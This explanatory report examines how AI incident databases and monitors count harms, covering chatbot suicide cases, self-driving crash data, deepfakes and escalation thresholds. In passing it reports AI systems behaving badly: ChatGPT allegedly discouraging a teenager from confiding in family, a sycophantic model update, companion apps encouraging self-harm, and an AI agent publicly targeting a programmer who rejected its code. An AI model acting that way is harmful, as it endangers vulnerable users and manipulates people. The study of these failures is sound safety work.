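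Editors of the AI Incident Database treat a second article or a later lawsuit about the same event as another "report" on that incident. They can also file a separate event with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm as a "variant" of an earlier one. This saves work, but one fault that hurts many people in the same way may then appear as a single incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and finds that some kinds of incident have no clear boundaries.

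Incident counts are especially hard to interpret when a single incident involves many people. The AI Incident Database's page on *ChatGPT users* counts "large-scale mental health crises" as one incident and the delusions of several users as another. A couple stranded after a hike in Japan because ChatGPT reportedly gave them the wrong ropeway hours also counts as one incident.

The OECD monitor uses a small model to discard irrelevant news events and a larger one to classify the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common label. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to be mistakenly recorded as a separate event. The software can also group too much together. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* combines dozens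 of reported cases into one incident, and its list of articles includes a guide to using apps inside ChatGPT.

The MIT tracker rates each incident for 13 types of harm on a five-level scale. MIT reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Because the tracker draws on the AI Incident Database, a trend that appears in both is still supported by only one source. The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events, such as users' growing dependence on a companion app.

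### From a news story to an entry

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death* (2025), he had allegedly talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts since January. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that its design choices encouraged dependence and that its safeguards failed.

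Daniel Atherton, an editor, created incident 1192 that same day. The attached documents include a New York Times article about Raine, which is Report 6150 in the database. The entry uses the date of death as the incident date and describes the parents' claims as allegations. A language model then classified the incident under "overreliance and unsafe use" in MIT's scheme.

The database recorded the case as soon as possible after it became public, but by then 137 days had passed since the death. The hypothetical service would have released four or five new model versions in that time.

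The entry now has nine reports, but not all of them independently confirm the incident. The BBC's article is listed twice under different web addresses, one report is OpenAI's response, and another is a Washington Post article about a different family.

The OECD monitor has an incident about the same death, dated 25 November, more than seven months after the death. Its software built the entry, *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (OECD, 2025), from coverage of OpenAI's reply in court. If the lawsuit in August also produced an incident, the monitor counts one death twice. One of the entry's articles is about advertising in the Christmas shopping season. The generated explanation states that ChatGPT's answers "directly contributed to the harm", which OpenAI was disputing in court, so the human editor's "allegedly" is more accurate.

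### What a raw count mixes together

The number of entries about a chat tool depends on three things:

entries = harms per conversation × conversations × share of harms that become entries

Suppose a chat tool was involved in 40 serious harms last year and one in ten was recorded in a public incident database, making four entries. This year there are 12 entries. The tool may have become three times as dangerous, or people may be using it three times as much. Journalists may also have started looking for such cases after a famous lawsuit, so that three in ten become entries instead of one. Entries would also triple if use and the chance of being reported both doubled while harm per conversation fell by a quarter (2 × 2 × 0.75 = 3), even though the tool had become safer.

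The share of incidents that become database entries can change for many reasons, including the editors' capacity to research and write them. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Harm inside private organisations is probably under-represented.

Incident databases also keep adding old events, so the number of incidents recorded for past years keeps rising. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed a new entry about a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024. Prosecutors had described in the indictment how the attacker used ChatGPT to plan it. Another new entry concerned a Kansas police officer whose arrest a local station had reported in 2022.

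*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports from the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which is what the monitor measures. To turn the counts into rates of harm, researchers would also need to know how much people used each system, which is rarely public for chat tools.

### Six phases borrowed from public health

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explores how to use these data despite their faults. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments could not count infections accurately but still had to act, so they relied on broad phases such as acceleration, peak and decline. The paper proposes six phases for a type of AI incident.

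| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very few relative to use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high rate relative to use |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe results |
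| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild relative to use, because controls work |

A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working. The researchers suggest that governments merely watch harms in the first two phases and immediately investigate any that are expanding rapidly or are endemic and unmitigated.

The labels that incident databases use can be influential. A blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale".

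The statistical method adjusts the number of incidents for reporting delays, the amount of use and media attention, as far as possible with the available data. It then assigns a phase based on the current level of risk and its recent trend. Testing whether this works required a type of incident for which better figures exist.

### Self-driving cars as a test

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Because the reports are compulsory, they do not depend on journalists' interest. Abraham and colleagues compared them with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, so either the dates or the total must be wrong.

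The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none, so the database accounted for about 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in collisions. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with a two-month delay, and none of the delays the researchers tried gave a statistically significant result.

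They then assigned a phase to every month, once from the database and once from the official reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, as with the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

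A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement here, so

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

In other words, the phases matched in 13 of the 85 months, when luck would have produced about eight.

The comparison made part of this failure inevitable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which the scheme labels "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. About a third of the other 39 months did match. The official figures also include minor collisions that no newspaper would report. The database might track serious crashes better than collisions in general, but the researchers did not test that.

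They also ran an algorithm that looks for lasting changes in the average of a series. It found five turning points in the official reports and three in the database. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other three in the official reports, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, did not appear in the database.

A more worrying case is Cruise, which suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none. But the risk score based on the database rose slightly, because the accident and the suspension attracted so much coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the score would not have helped anyone judge whether the suspension had worked.

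Comparing incidents with miles driven is useful, though it shows less than the researchers suggest. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents against 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents was flat while the rate per mile fell, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the incidents reflect more driving rather than greater danger. But the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.274), and some of the incidents happened outside California, while the mileage covers only California.

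Chat tools would probably do worse on such a test, because a crash happens on a public street, often with witnesses, while a harmful conversation may stay private until a family finds it.

### A deepfake warning found afterwards

There is no compulsory reporting of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings, usually of real people. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They predicted the number of incidents each month from the date, Google searches for "deepfake", and the popularity of eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where developers share software. They measured popularity by the stars users had given each project, giving less weight to older stars. They then looked for lasting changes in the gap between the actual and predicted numbers.

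The algorithm placed a break in March 2022. Over the 43 months from that point, the adjusted risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. The number of incidents stayed near zero in 2022 and surged in 2023, so the problem seems to have shown up in the adjusted figures almost a year before it did in the incident count.

However, the researchers found the March 2022 break using data up to September 2025, so the algorithm could use three years of later incidents. Someone who ran it in the summer of 2022 would have had only a few months of data after the break, and the database was then gaining less than one deepfake incident a month. To claim an early warning, the researchers would have to repeat the analysis for each month using only the data available then, as Dai and colleagues did with Reddit posts about ChatGPT.

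The date also moves when the settings change. With the algorithm set to find more breaks, the March 2022 break disappeared. Risk instead began to rise in October 2021 and jumped in January 2023, about when the unadjusted numbers did. Giving less weight to old GitHub stars moved the main break to February 2022. One check placed it in September 2021, even though it used the same star weighting and sensitivity setting as the main analysis. The supposed warning could therefore have come more than a year before the surge or not at all.

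The paper's explanation for the March 2022 break has a similar problem. It attributes the break to the mainstream release of Roop and FaceFusion, two face-swapping tools, but its appendix describes Roop as the tool that triggered "the 2023 viral explosion". If Roop came out in 2023, it might explain that surge but not a break the year before. The explanation needs checking against both projects' release histories before anyone repeats it.

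The phase labels are even less reliable. From February to September 2025, the database gained an average of 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. But the GitHub projects had become so popular that the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average, and in the more detailed analysis the six-phase rules classify those months as "rare, mitigated". A regulator who trusted that label would have relaxed when incidents were most frequent. GitHub stars are also a weak measure of use, since most people who make deepfakes with an app will never star the project behind it.

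One finding, that deepfake risk was low in the early years and higher later, holds up under all the reasonable settings the researchers tried. This is useful history, but it shows little about how soon anyone could have known about the increase.

### What experts can add

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know a technology can use the same data where algorithms cannot, much as health officials weigh several kinds of evidence before declaring the phase of an epidemic. They do not claim that their algorithms work on their own, and they write in an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

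Their example uses self-driving incidents in California. They excluded Tesla's cars, which human drivers were supervising. They assumed that no company would knowingly make its cars less safe, so total risk depended mainly on how far the cars drove. They then picked out three events in the news reports that marked a change: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that revealed the company's expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. They say two of these match the most important turning points in the official reports. The closest official dates are December 2021 and August 2023, which are six months and two months earlier.

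This is a plausible reading, and it identified the Cruise period, which the algorithm missed. But the researchers did it themselves, in the same paper as the official figures, without convening a panel or setting a rule for what would count as a match. In a better test, several experts would date the turning points from the database alone before anyone compared their answers with the official reports. The researchers also acknowledge that their method identified changes in how much companies were driving, not in how dangerous each car was.

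A new version of a chat tool is not always as safe as the last. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, unintentionally made ChatGPT worse. Experts who assumed that each version was at least as safe as the one before would attribute a rise in incidents to growing use, and would miss the failures that an early-warning system is meant to find.

Abraham and colleagues' comparison of self-driving cars and deepfakes is more useful. After one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber was able to suspend its self-driving programme within days because it controlled the cars. Nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have already copied. Most chat tools are like the cars because the provider can withdraw a model version. Tools built on models that anyone can download are closer to deepfake software.

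### Cases, mechanisms and a lower bound

A database can show that a kind of harm has been publicly alleged at least a certain number of times, but the true number may be far higher. Companies filed 793 collision reports in the California data, while the database had 75 self-driving incidents from anywhere over more than ten years. Even if all 75 were among those collisions, it would have covered fewer than one in ten. So a provider can't assume that having no entries means it has had no incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against making the same assumption about countries and industries missing from the database.

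The entries are more useful for showing how harm happens. The AI Incident Database describes a 60-year-old man who went to hospital with bromide poisoning after ChatGPT reportedly suggested sodium bromide as a substitute for chloride. The invented service could write 50 questions about replacing salt and other everyday substances, phrase them as users might, and test every new model version with them. In the Raine entry, the parents allege that ChatGPT at times discouraged their son from confiding in his family. To test for this, the provider could run long simulated conversations with a distressed teenager and count how often the tool steers the user away from relatives. One well-documented case is enough to write a first version of either test, even if the provider doesn't know how common the failure is.

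## Separating more harm from more use

Incident counts mix harm with use, so *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then comparing how fast each has grown. Three of the researchers also worked on the six-phase scheme of Abraham and colleagues, but the newer method uses databases only to set a minimum and takes its main estimates from other sources.

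### Question, evidence and outcome

The analyst starts with a question in a fixed form called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe: among subjects with an opportunity for harm, how many risk events happen per timeframe? At the invented service, the analyst could ask in how many conversations each month a user asks about a prescribed medicine and the tool urges them to stop taking it. Changing the subject from conversations to users changes the answer, because someone who gets the same bad advice ten times then counts once.

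The analyst next estimates harm and exposure in each period, using the best evidence available:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines several partial sources into one estimate.
- Tier 3 asks experts for a plausible range.
- Tier 4 is abstention, for cases where the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

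The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it stops people from mistaking missing data for an absence of harm.

Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the rate and exposure each rise or fall. The invented service in the table starts with 1,000 bad answers in 1 million conversations about medicines, a rate of 0.1%.

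| Outcome | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Example a year later | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rises | Rises | 3,000 in 2 million (0.15%) | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rises | Falls | 1,500 in 2 million (0.075%) | Keep monitoring in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falls | Rises | 800 in 500,000 (0.16%) | Protect the people still exposed and find the cause |
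| Receding | Falls | Falls | 300 in 500,000 (0.06%) | Continue the current approach |

The mitigating example has 500 more bad answers than the year before, and the concentrating example has 200 fewer. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want people to read the category alongside the totals.

### Suicide and self-harm conversations in the United States

Their main case concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 had the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or behaviour, or failing to discourage them. They found no direct measurement of this, so they combined partial sources.

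| Input | Value | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 | Use grew in a straight line between these dates |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot use | About 75%, falling to about 60% | Shares of web traffic match shares of users |
| Users in the US | 18% | The share was the same throughout, and for every chatbot |
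| Users who raise suicide or self-harm in a week | 0.15% | OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for ChatGPT applies to every chatbot since January 2024, with one conversation per user |
| Conversations answered badly | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | ChatGPT's results on test conversations apply to real ones, and to every chatbot |

In January 2024, ChatGPT had 140 million users, of whom 18%, or about 25 million, were in the US. ChatGPT users made up 75% of US chatbot users, so about 34 million people in the US used chatbots. If 0.15% of them raised suicide or self-harm each week, that was about 50,000 conversations a week, of which chatbots answered 30,000 badly. By December 2025, there were 243 million US chatbot users and, at the same rate, about 365,000 such conversations a week.

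Over the full years, relevant conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, while badly answered ones grew by a factor of 1.7, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The outcome is mitigating because harm grew more slowly than use, and the share of conversations answered badly fell from 60% to 33%.

Mengesha and colleagues give each harm total an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning a 95% chance that the true figure lies between half and twice the estimate. Each exposure total gets a factor of 1.5. A program then draws random values for all four totals, works out the resulting outcome, and repeats this many times. A draw is unclassifiable if exposure or the rate changes by less than about 5%.

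With the rounded totals, about 82% of draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and 4% are too flat to classify. The program then adjusts for uncertainty about the direction of each trend. It subtracts the share of draws in which the rate rises from the share in which it falls, which leaves about 69%. It does the same for exposure, but this changes nothing because exposure rises in almost every draw. The program divides the 69% between mitigating and escalating in their original proportions and counts the rest as unclassifiable. The published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

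These percentages depend on uncertainty factors that are rough guesses. The program also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of conversations answered badly. If they had overestimated the number of users, both totals would be too high but the rate would be unaffected. Treating that part of the error as shared would raise the mitigating weight to about 80%. But a factor of 2 may be too small for the uncertainty in the share answered badly.

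### Which assumptions matter

Errors in the number of conversations can change the totals without changing the rate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that has become more global, so a fixed US share of 18% may overstate American growth. If the share had been 15% in 2025, there would have been 10 million relevant conversations instead of 12 million, and 3.3 million bad answers instead of 4 million. The rate would still have fallen to 56% of its earlier level.

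The definition of a relevant conversation could matter more. OpenAI's 0.15% covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the question covers anyone seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 0.21% of 620,699 ChatGPT conversations as being about mental health under a strict definition and 4.90% under a broad one. The broad figure is doubtful because the classifier had a specificity of 95%, so false positives alone could account for it. Still, the 12 million could easily be several times too low. The threefold growth would hold as long as the definition missed the same proportion in both years.

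The share of conversations answered badly is the weakest input because it comes from deliberately hard test conversations. OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent average traffic, and gives the same warning about its safety tests in the GPT-5.1 system card.

Evidence from one specialised product suggests that failures are much rarer in ordinary use than in tests. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and then examined 20,000 real conversations with it. When a test disguised harmful requests about suicide and self-harm as material for a presentation, 10% of Ash's replies were harmful. Among the real conversations, either Ash's safety classifier or clinicians identified 536 as involving suicide or self-harm. In three of these (about 0.6%), the clinicians found that a user had mentioned self-harm and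 Ash had offered no crisis resources. The gap is large, although the two rates measure different failures, the clinicians reviewed only conversations that software had flagged, and four of the paper's six authors work for Ash's maker.

Chatbots did much worse in other real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. If failing to discourage self-harm counts as a bad answer, as it does for Mengesha and colleagues, the failure rate was about 44%. These logs are no more typical of ordinary use than OpenAI's tests, but they show that the failure rate can be high among some users.

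If the true failure rate were a tenth as high in every month, 2025 would have 400,000 bad answers instead of 4 million, but the trend would be the same. The classification depends on how much the answers improved.

### Recalculating the improvement

Mengesha and colleagues assume that bad answers fell from 60% with GPT-4o to 8% with the October 2025 version of GPT-5, a drop of 87%. The final step, from 20% to 8%, is a 60% drop, close to the 65% OpenAI estimated in real traffic. But clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October model on hard cases found only 52% fewer undesired answers. In separate hard tests in the addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, unsafe replies fell between August and October by 47% for self-harm intent and 44% for self-harm instructions.

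A plausible alternative uses the clinicians' figure and keeps the other inputs the same. Suppose 60% of answers were bad until the end of September 2025, and the October update cut that share by 52%, to 29%. Bad answers in 2025 would then total 5.9 million, and the rate would be 81% of its 2024 level.

The estimate also assumes that every chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT. Companion apps are a particular worry. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested them with simulated users who were planning suicide. In 170 of 240 trials, the app glorified, normalised or encouraged self-harm, or gave harmful information about methods. A second alternative therefore keeps the published figures for ChatGPT but leaves all other chatbots at 60%.

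The table gives the results of running both alternatives through the same formulas, with the same uncertainty factors.

| Assumption | Bad answers in 2025 | Rate compared with 2024 | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.0 million | 0.56 | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
| Answers improved by 52%, in October | 5.9 million | 0.81 | 18% | 72% | 10% |
| Only ChatGPT improved | 5.2 million | 0.72 | 31% | 57% | 12% |

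Mitigating has more weight than escalating in every row, so the evidence leans towards chatbots having become safer per conversation. Under either alternative, though, the most likely verdict is "unclassifiable", meaning that nobody can tell. The first alternative is slightly pessimistic because it assumes the August model had not improved at all. If that model had already made half of the progress, the unclassifiable weight would be 64%.

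### Two entries that swamped the database count

Mengesha and colleagues also used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching incidents and estimate the number of cases of harm in each. They found two incidents in 2024, both individual suicides, for a total of two cases of harm. They found 12 incidents in 2025, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people, and three described safety tests in which chatbots had given bad answers. The other three were composite entries, which cover many cases, and two of them accounted for almost all of the increase. One concerned a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerned an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms.

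The OpenAI entry measures exposure rather than harm, because it counts users who show signs of suicidal thinking whether or not the chatbot answers them badly. It also seems to draw on the same kind of OpenAI estimate as the main calculation, so it can't serve as an independent check.

The search software is supposed to abstain if either period has fewer than three matching incidents, and 2024 had only two. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless say the database figures point in the same direction as their main estimate. Matches in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, only one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

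The program discards any random draw of harm that falls below the database's minimum. Here even the highest figure, 110,025, is less than 3% of the estimated 4 million bad answers, so this rule has almost no effect on the weights. The same problem appears in the researchers' case on deepfake investment scams, where the database's count of victims in 2025 was between 23 and 970,166.

### What a comparison of two years misses

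Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike that rises and falls within a period, and their own figures contain one. Under the published assumptions, bad answers rose from about 30,000 a week in January 2024 to nearly 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December 2025. About 3.2 million of the 4 million bad answers in 2025 came before August. The annual totals show only that harm grew by a factor of 1.7.

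ChatGPT's April 2025 update does not show up in the calculation, which uses the same 60% for every month from January 2024 to July 2025. Comparing 2025 with 2026 could mislead in the other direction. If the failure rate stayed at 8% throughout 2026, it would be far below the 2025 average of 33%, and chatbots would appear to have become much safer in 2026 even though the rate had not changed since October 2025. A provider that releases model versions monthly should compare versions or months instead of years.

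Averages can also hide a group for whom the tool is getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues raise this problem about teenagers. Suppose the invented service answers badly in 40% of 100,000 conversations with teenagers and 20% of 900,000 conversations with adults. The overall rate is 22%. A year later, use has doubled in both groups, and the rate has risen to 60% for teenagers and fallen to 10% for adults. The overall rate is now 15%, so the outcome is mitigating overall even though it is escalating for teenagers.

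The method can't find a new kind of harm, because the analyst has to name the risk event first. Once user reports or grouped summaries have revealed a problem, such as grief for a withdrawn model, a SORT question can help show whether the problem is growing.

Deliberate misuse is harder still to assess, because attackers hide their activity and their failed attempts usually go unrecorded. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, the researchers had one source, in which recorded breaches at large organisations fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They could not estimate the number of attacks, so they abstained. They also abstained on deepfake investment scams, although complaints about investment fraud of all kinds had risen from about 48,000 to 73,000, because scammers may have become more persuasive or may have been trying more often.

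### The provider figures that would help most

The self-driving car case shows the value of direct measurement. Companies had to report their crashes, which totaled 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. The exposure estimates were as uncertain as those for chatbots, but the crash totals needed an uncertainty factor of only 1.1, and the mitigating weight was 91%.

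The same formulas can show which figures would help most in the self-harm case. If the estimates stayed the same but the harm totals had a factor of 1.1, the mitigating weight would rise from 58.6% to about 93%. If the exposure totals had that factor instead, it would rise only to about 67%. The most useful figure would therefore be the share of real conversations about suicide and self-harm that each model version answers badly, measured every month on a random sample, using the same definition.

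OpenAI has probably already estimated something close to this, because it needed the rates before and after the change to work out a 65% fall in undesired replies in real traffic. Its October announcement gave only the reduction. Publishing both rates, with the sample sizes and the grader's error rates, would replace the most doubtful input in the calculation.

Such a measurement does not need a large sample. The invented service, with about 15,000 relevant conversations a week, could draw 5,000 at random. If 2% of those were answered badly, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points, before allowing for grading mistakes.

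The next most useful figures are the same rates from other providers. By May 2026, Google had not published a Gemini equivalent of OpenAI's 0.15% figure, although Gemini was the second most used chatbot. Counts of conversations by country and month would then replace the assumptions about US users and about one conversation per person.

Separate figures for teenagers would show whether the overall average hides a worsening problem among them. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Such figures depend on knowing which users are teenagers. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, has pointed out that outsiders don't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. If many pass as adults, their conversations will be counted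 with those of adults.

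## Setting thresholds for escalation

A provider that measures its failure rate accurately every month still has to decide how large a rise requires action. If it waits until the rate has gone up, the people deciding will include those who built the new version and want to keep it. OpenAI's staff were in that position in April 2025, when they had no agreed limit for sycophancy.

A threshold must specify the quantity to monitor, the change that triggers escalation, the period over which that change is measured, and who must be told. The table applies this to the medicine fault at the fictional service.

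| | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Dangerous medical advice | Share of a random daily sample of conversations in which the tool urges someone to stop a prescribed medicine |
| Change | A significant increase | Twice the rate measured in January |
| Period | Recently | Checked every day, with evidence carried over from earlier days |
| Recipient | Management | The manager on call, who can withdraw the version, and the head of safety |

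Even laws can be unclear about how often to calculate a rate. EU payment rules tell companies to calculate fraud rates on a "rolling quarterly basis (90 days)". Someone asked the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, whether that meant every day or once every 90 days. A company that calculates daily could notice a wave of fraud weeks earlier than one that calculates every 90 days.

English hospitals have had thresholds of this kind since 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes how a unit at Imperial College London monitors deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at each hospital trust. When deaths stay above the expected number for long enough to cross a preset limit, the unit writes to the trust's chief executive and sends a copy to the national regulator. The unit generated 860 alerts between April 2007 and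 October 2016. The regulator pursued 154 of the alerts from 2011 to 2013, and in 69% of those the hospitals found care that could be improved. There is no comparison group for that figure, and a careful review of any set of patients' notes might find something to improve. In 25% of the pursued alerts, the hospitals thought failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes.

The median time between crossing the limit and sending the letter was 15 weeks. The invented service would have released three new model versions in that time.

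### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues found no earlier work that tested escalation rules for AI against real incidents, so they wrote their own rules and tested them on ten incidents. An assessor uses the rules to decide when an incident needs an international response, which is a higher threshold than a provider's internal alarm. The team started with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which the assessor applies in order.

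| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. AI's role | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or did its developer lose control of it? |
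| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Which recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it at least level 4 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? |

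An incident goes straight to "escalate" if it meets criterion 3 or causes severe harm that is spreading across borders. "Alert" means countries should share information or offer help. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised deepfakes of real people | Escalate | Pattern of many small harms |
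| Psychological harm from conversations with chatbots | Escalate | Pattern of many small harms |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Researchers got into an exposed database of 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
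| An AI agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Military use of AI to choose targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent conversations by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

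The scheme worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage. It worked less well on the deepfakes and the psychological harm, the two cases most like the everyday failures of chat tools. Under the written rules, an incident that isn't on the immediate list escalates only if its severity is at least 4. When Gomez and colleagues scored these two cases against the scale's detailed descriptions, neither got above 3 in any category, though both scored 3 in several. The scale has no method for combining categories, but elsewhere the researchers argue that the deepfakes amount to level 4 or 5 when taken together. Escalating both cases may well be right, but the decision relied more on the researchers' judgement than on the rules.

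The school shooting case shows another gap in the scheme, which covers harm that AI causes but not a provider's failure to pass on a warning about a dangerous user. Providers need a separate rule for such warnings.

The test is also small. Even ten correct results out of ten would be consistent with a scheme that is wrong about one time in four. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results, with no independent list of incidents that deserved escalation. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The test is more useful for the four design faults it helped them find, which anyone can check against the text of existing rules.

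### Waiting for confirmed harm

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some AI companies to report serious incidents, but mostly only once harm has occurred. In the wording quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer may discover the theft the same day, but it cannot see what the thieves do next. Likewise, if a chat tool helps someone plan a biological weapon, the provider can see the conversation but not what that person does afterwards.

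Gomez and colleagues argue for escalating before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

Escalation thresholds for AI chat tools can be modelled on the International Health Regulations, which bind members of the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* lists four diseases for which a country must report even a single case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the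 country must report the event within 24 hours of making the assessment, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*.

The invented service could keep a similar list. One confirmed case would be enough to escalate if the tool gave usable instructions for a biological weapon, showed one user another user's private conversation, or described a suicide method to a user it had identified as a child. The events on the list have to be rare, because even something that happens in one conversation in a million would come up 50 times a week, and staff would soon treat it as routine. A person also has to confirm each case, because most of a classifier's flags for such rare events would be false.

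### Judging incidents one at a time

At the peak of the Grok incident, users were creating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so an assessor who scored each image separately would never escalate. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together.

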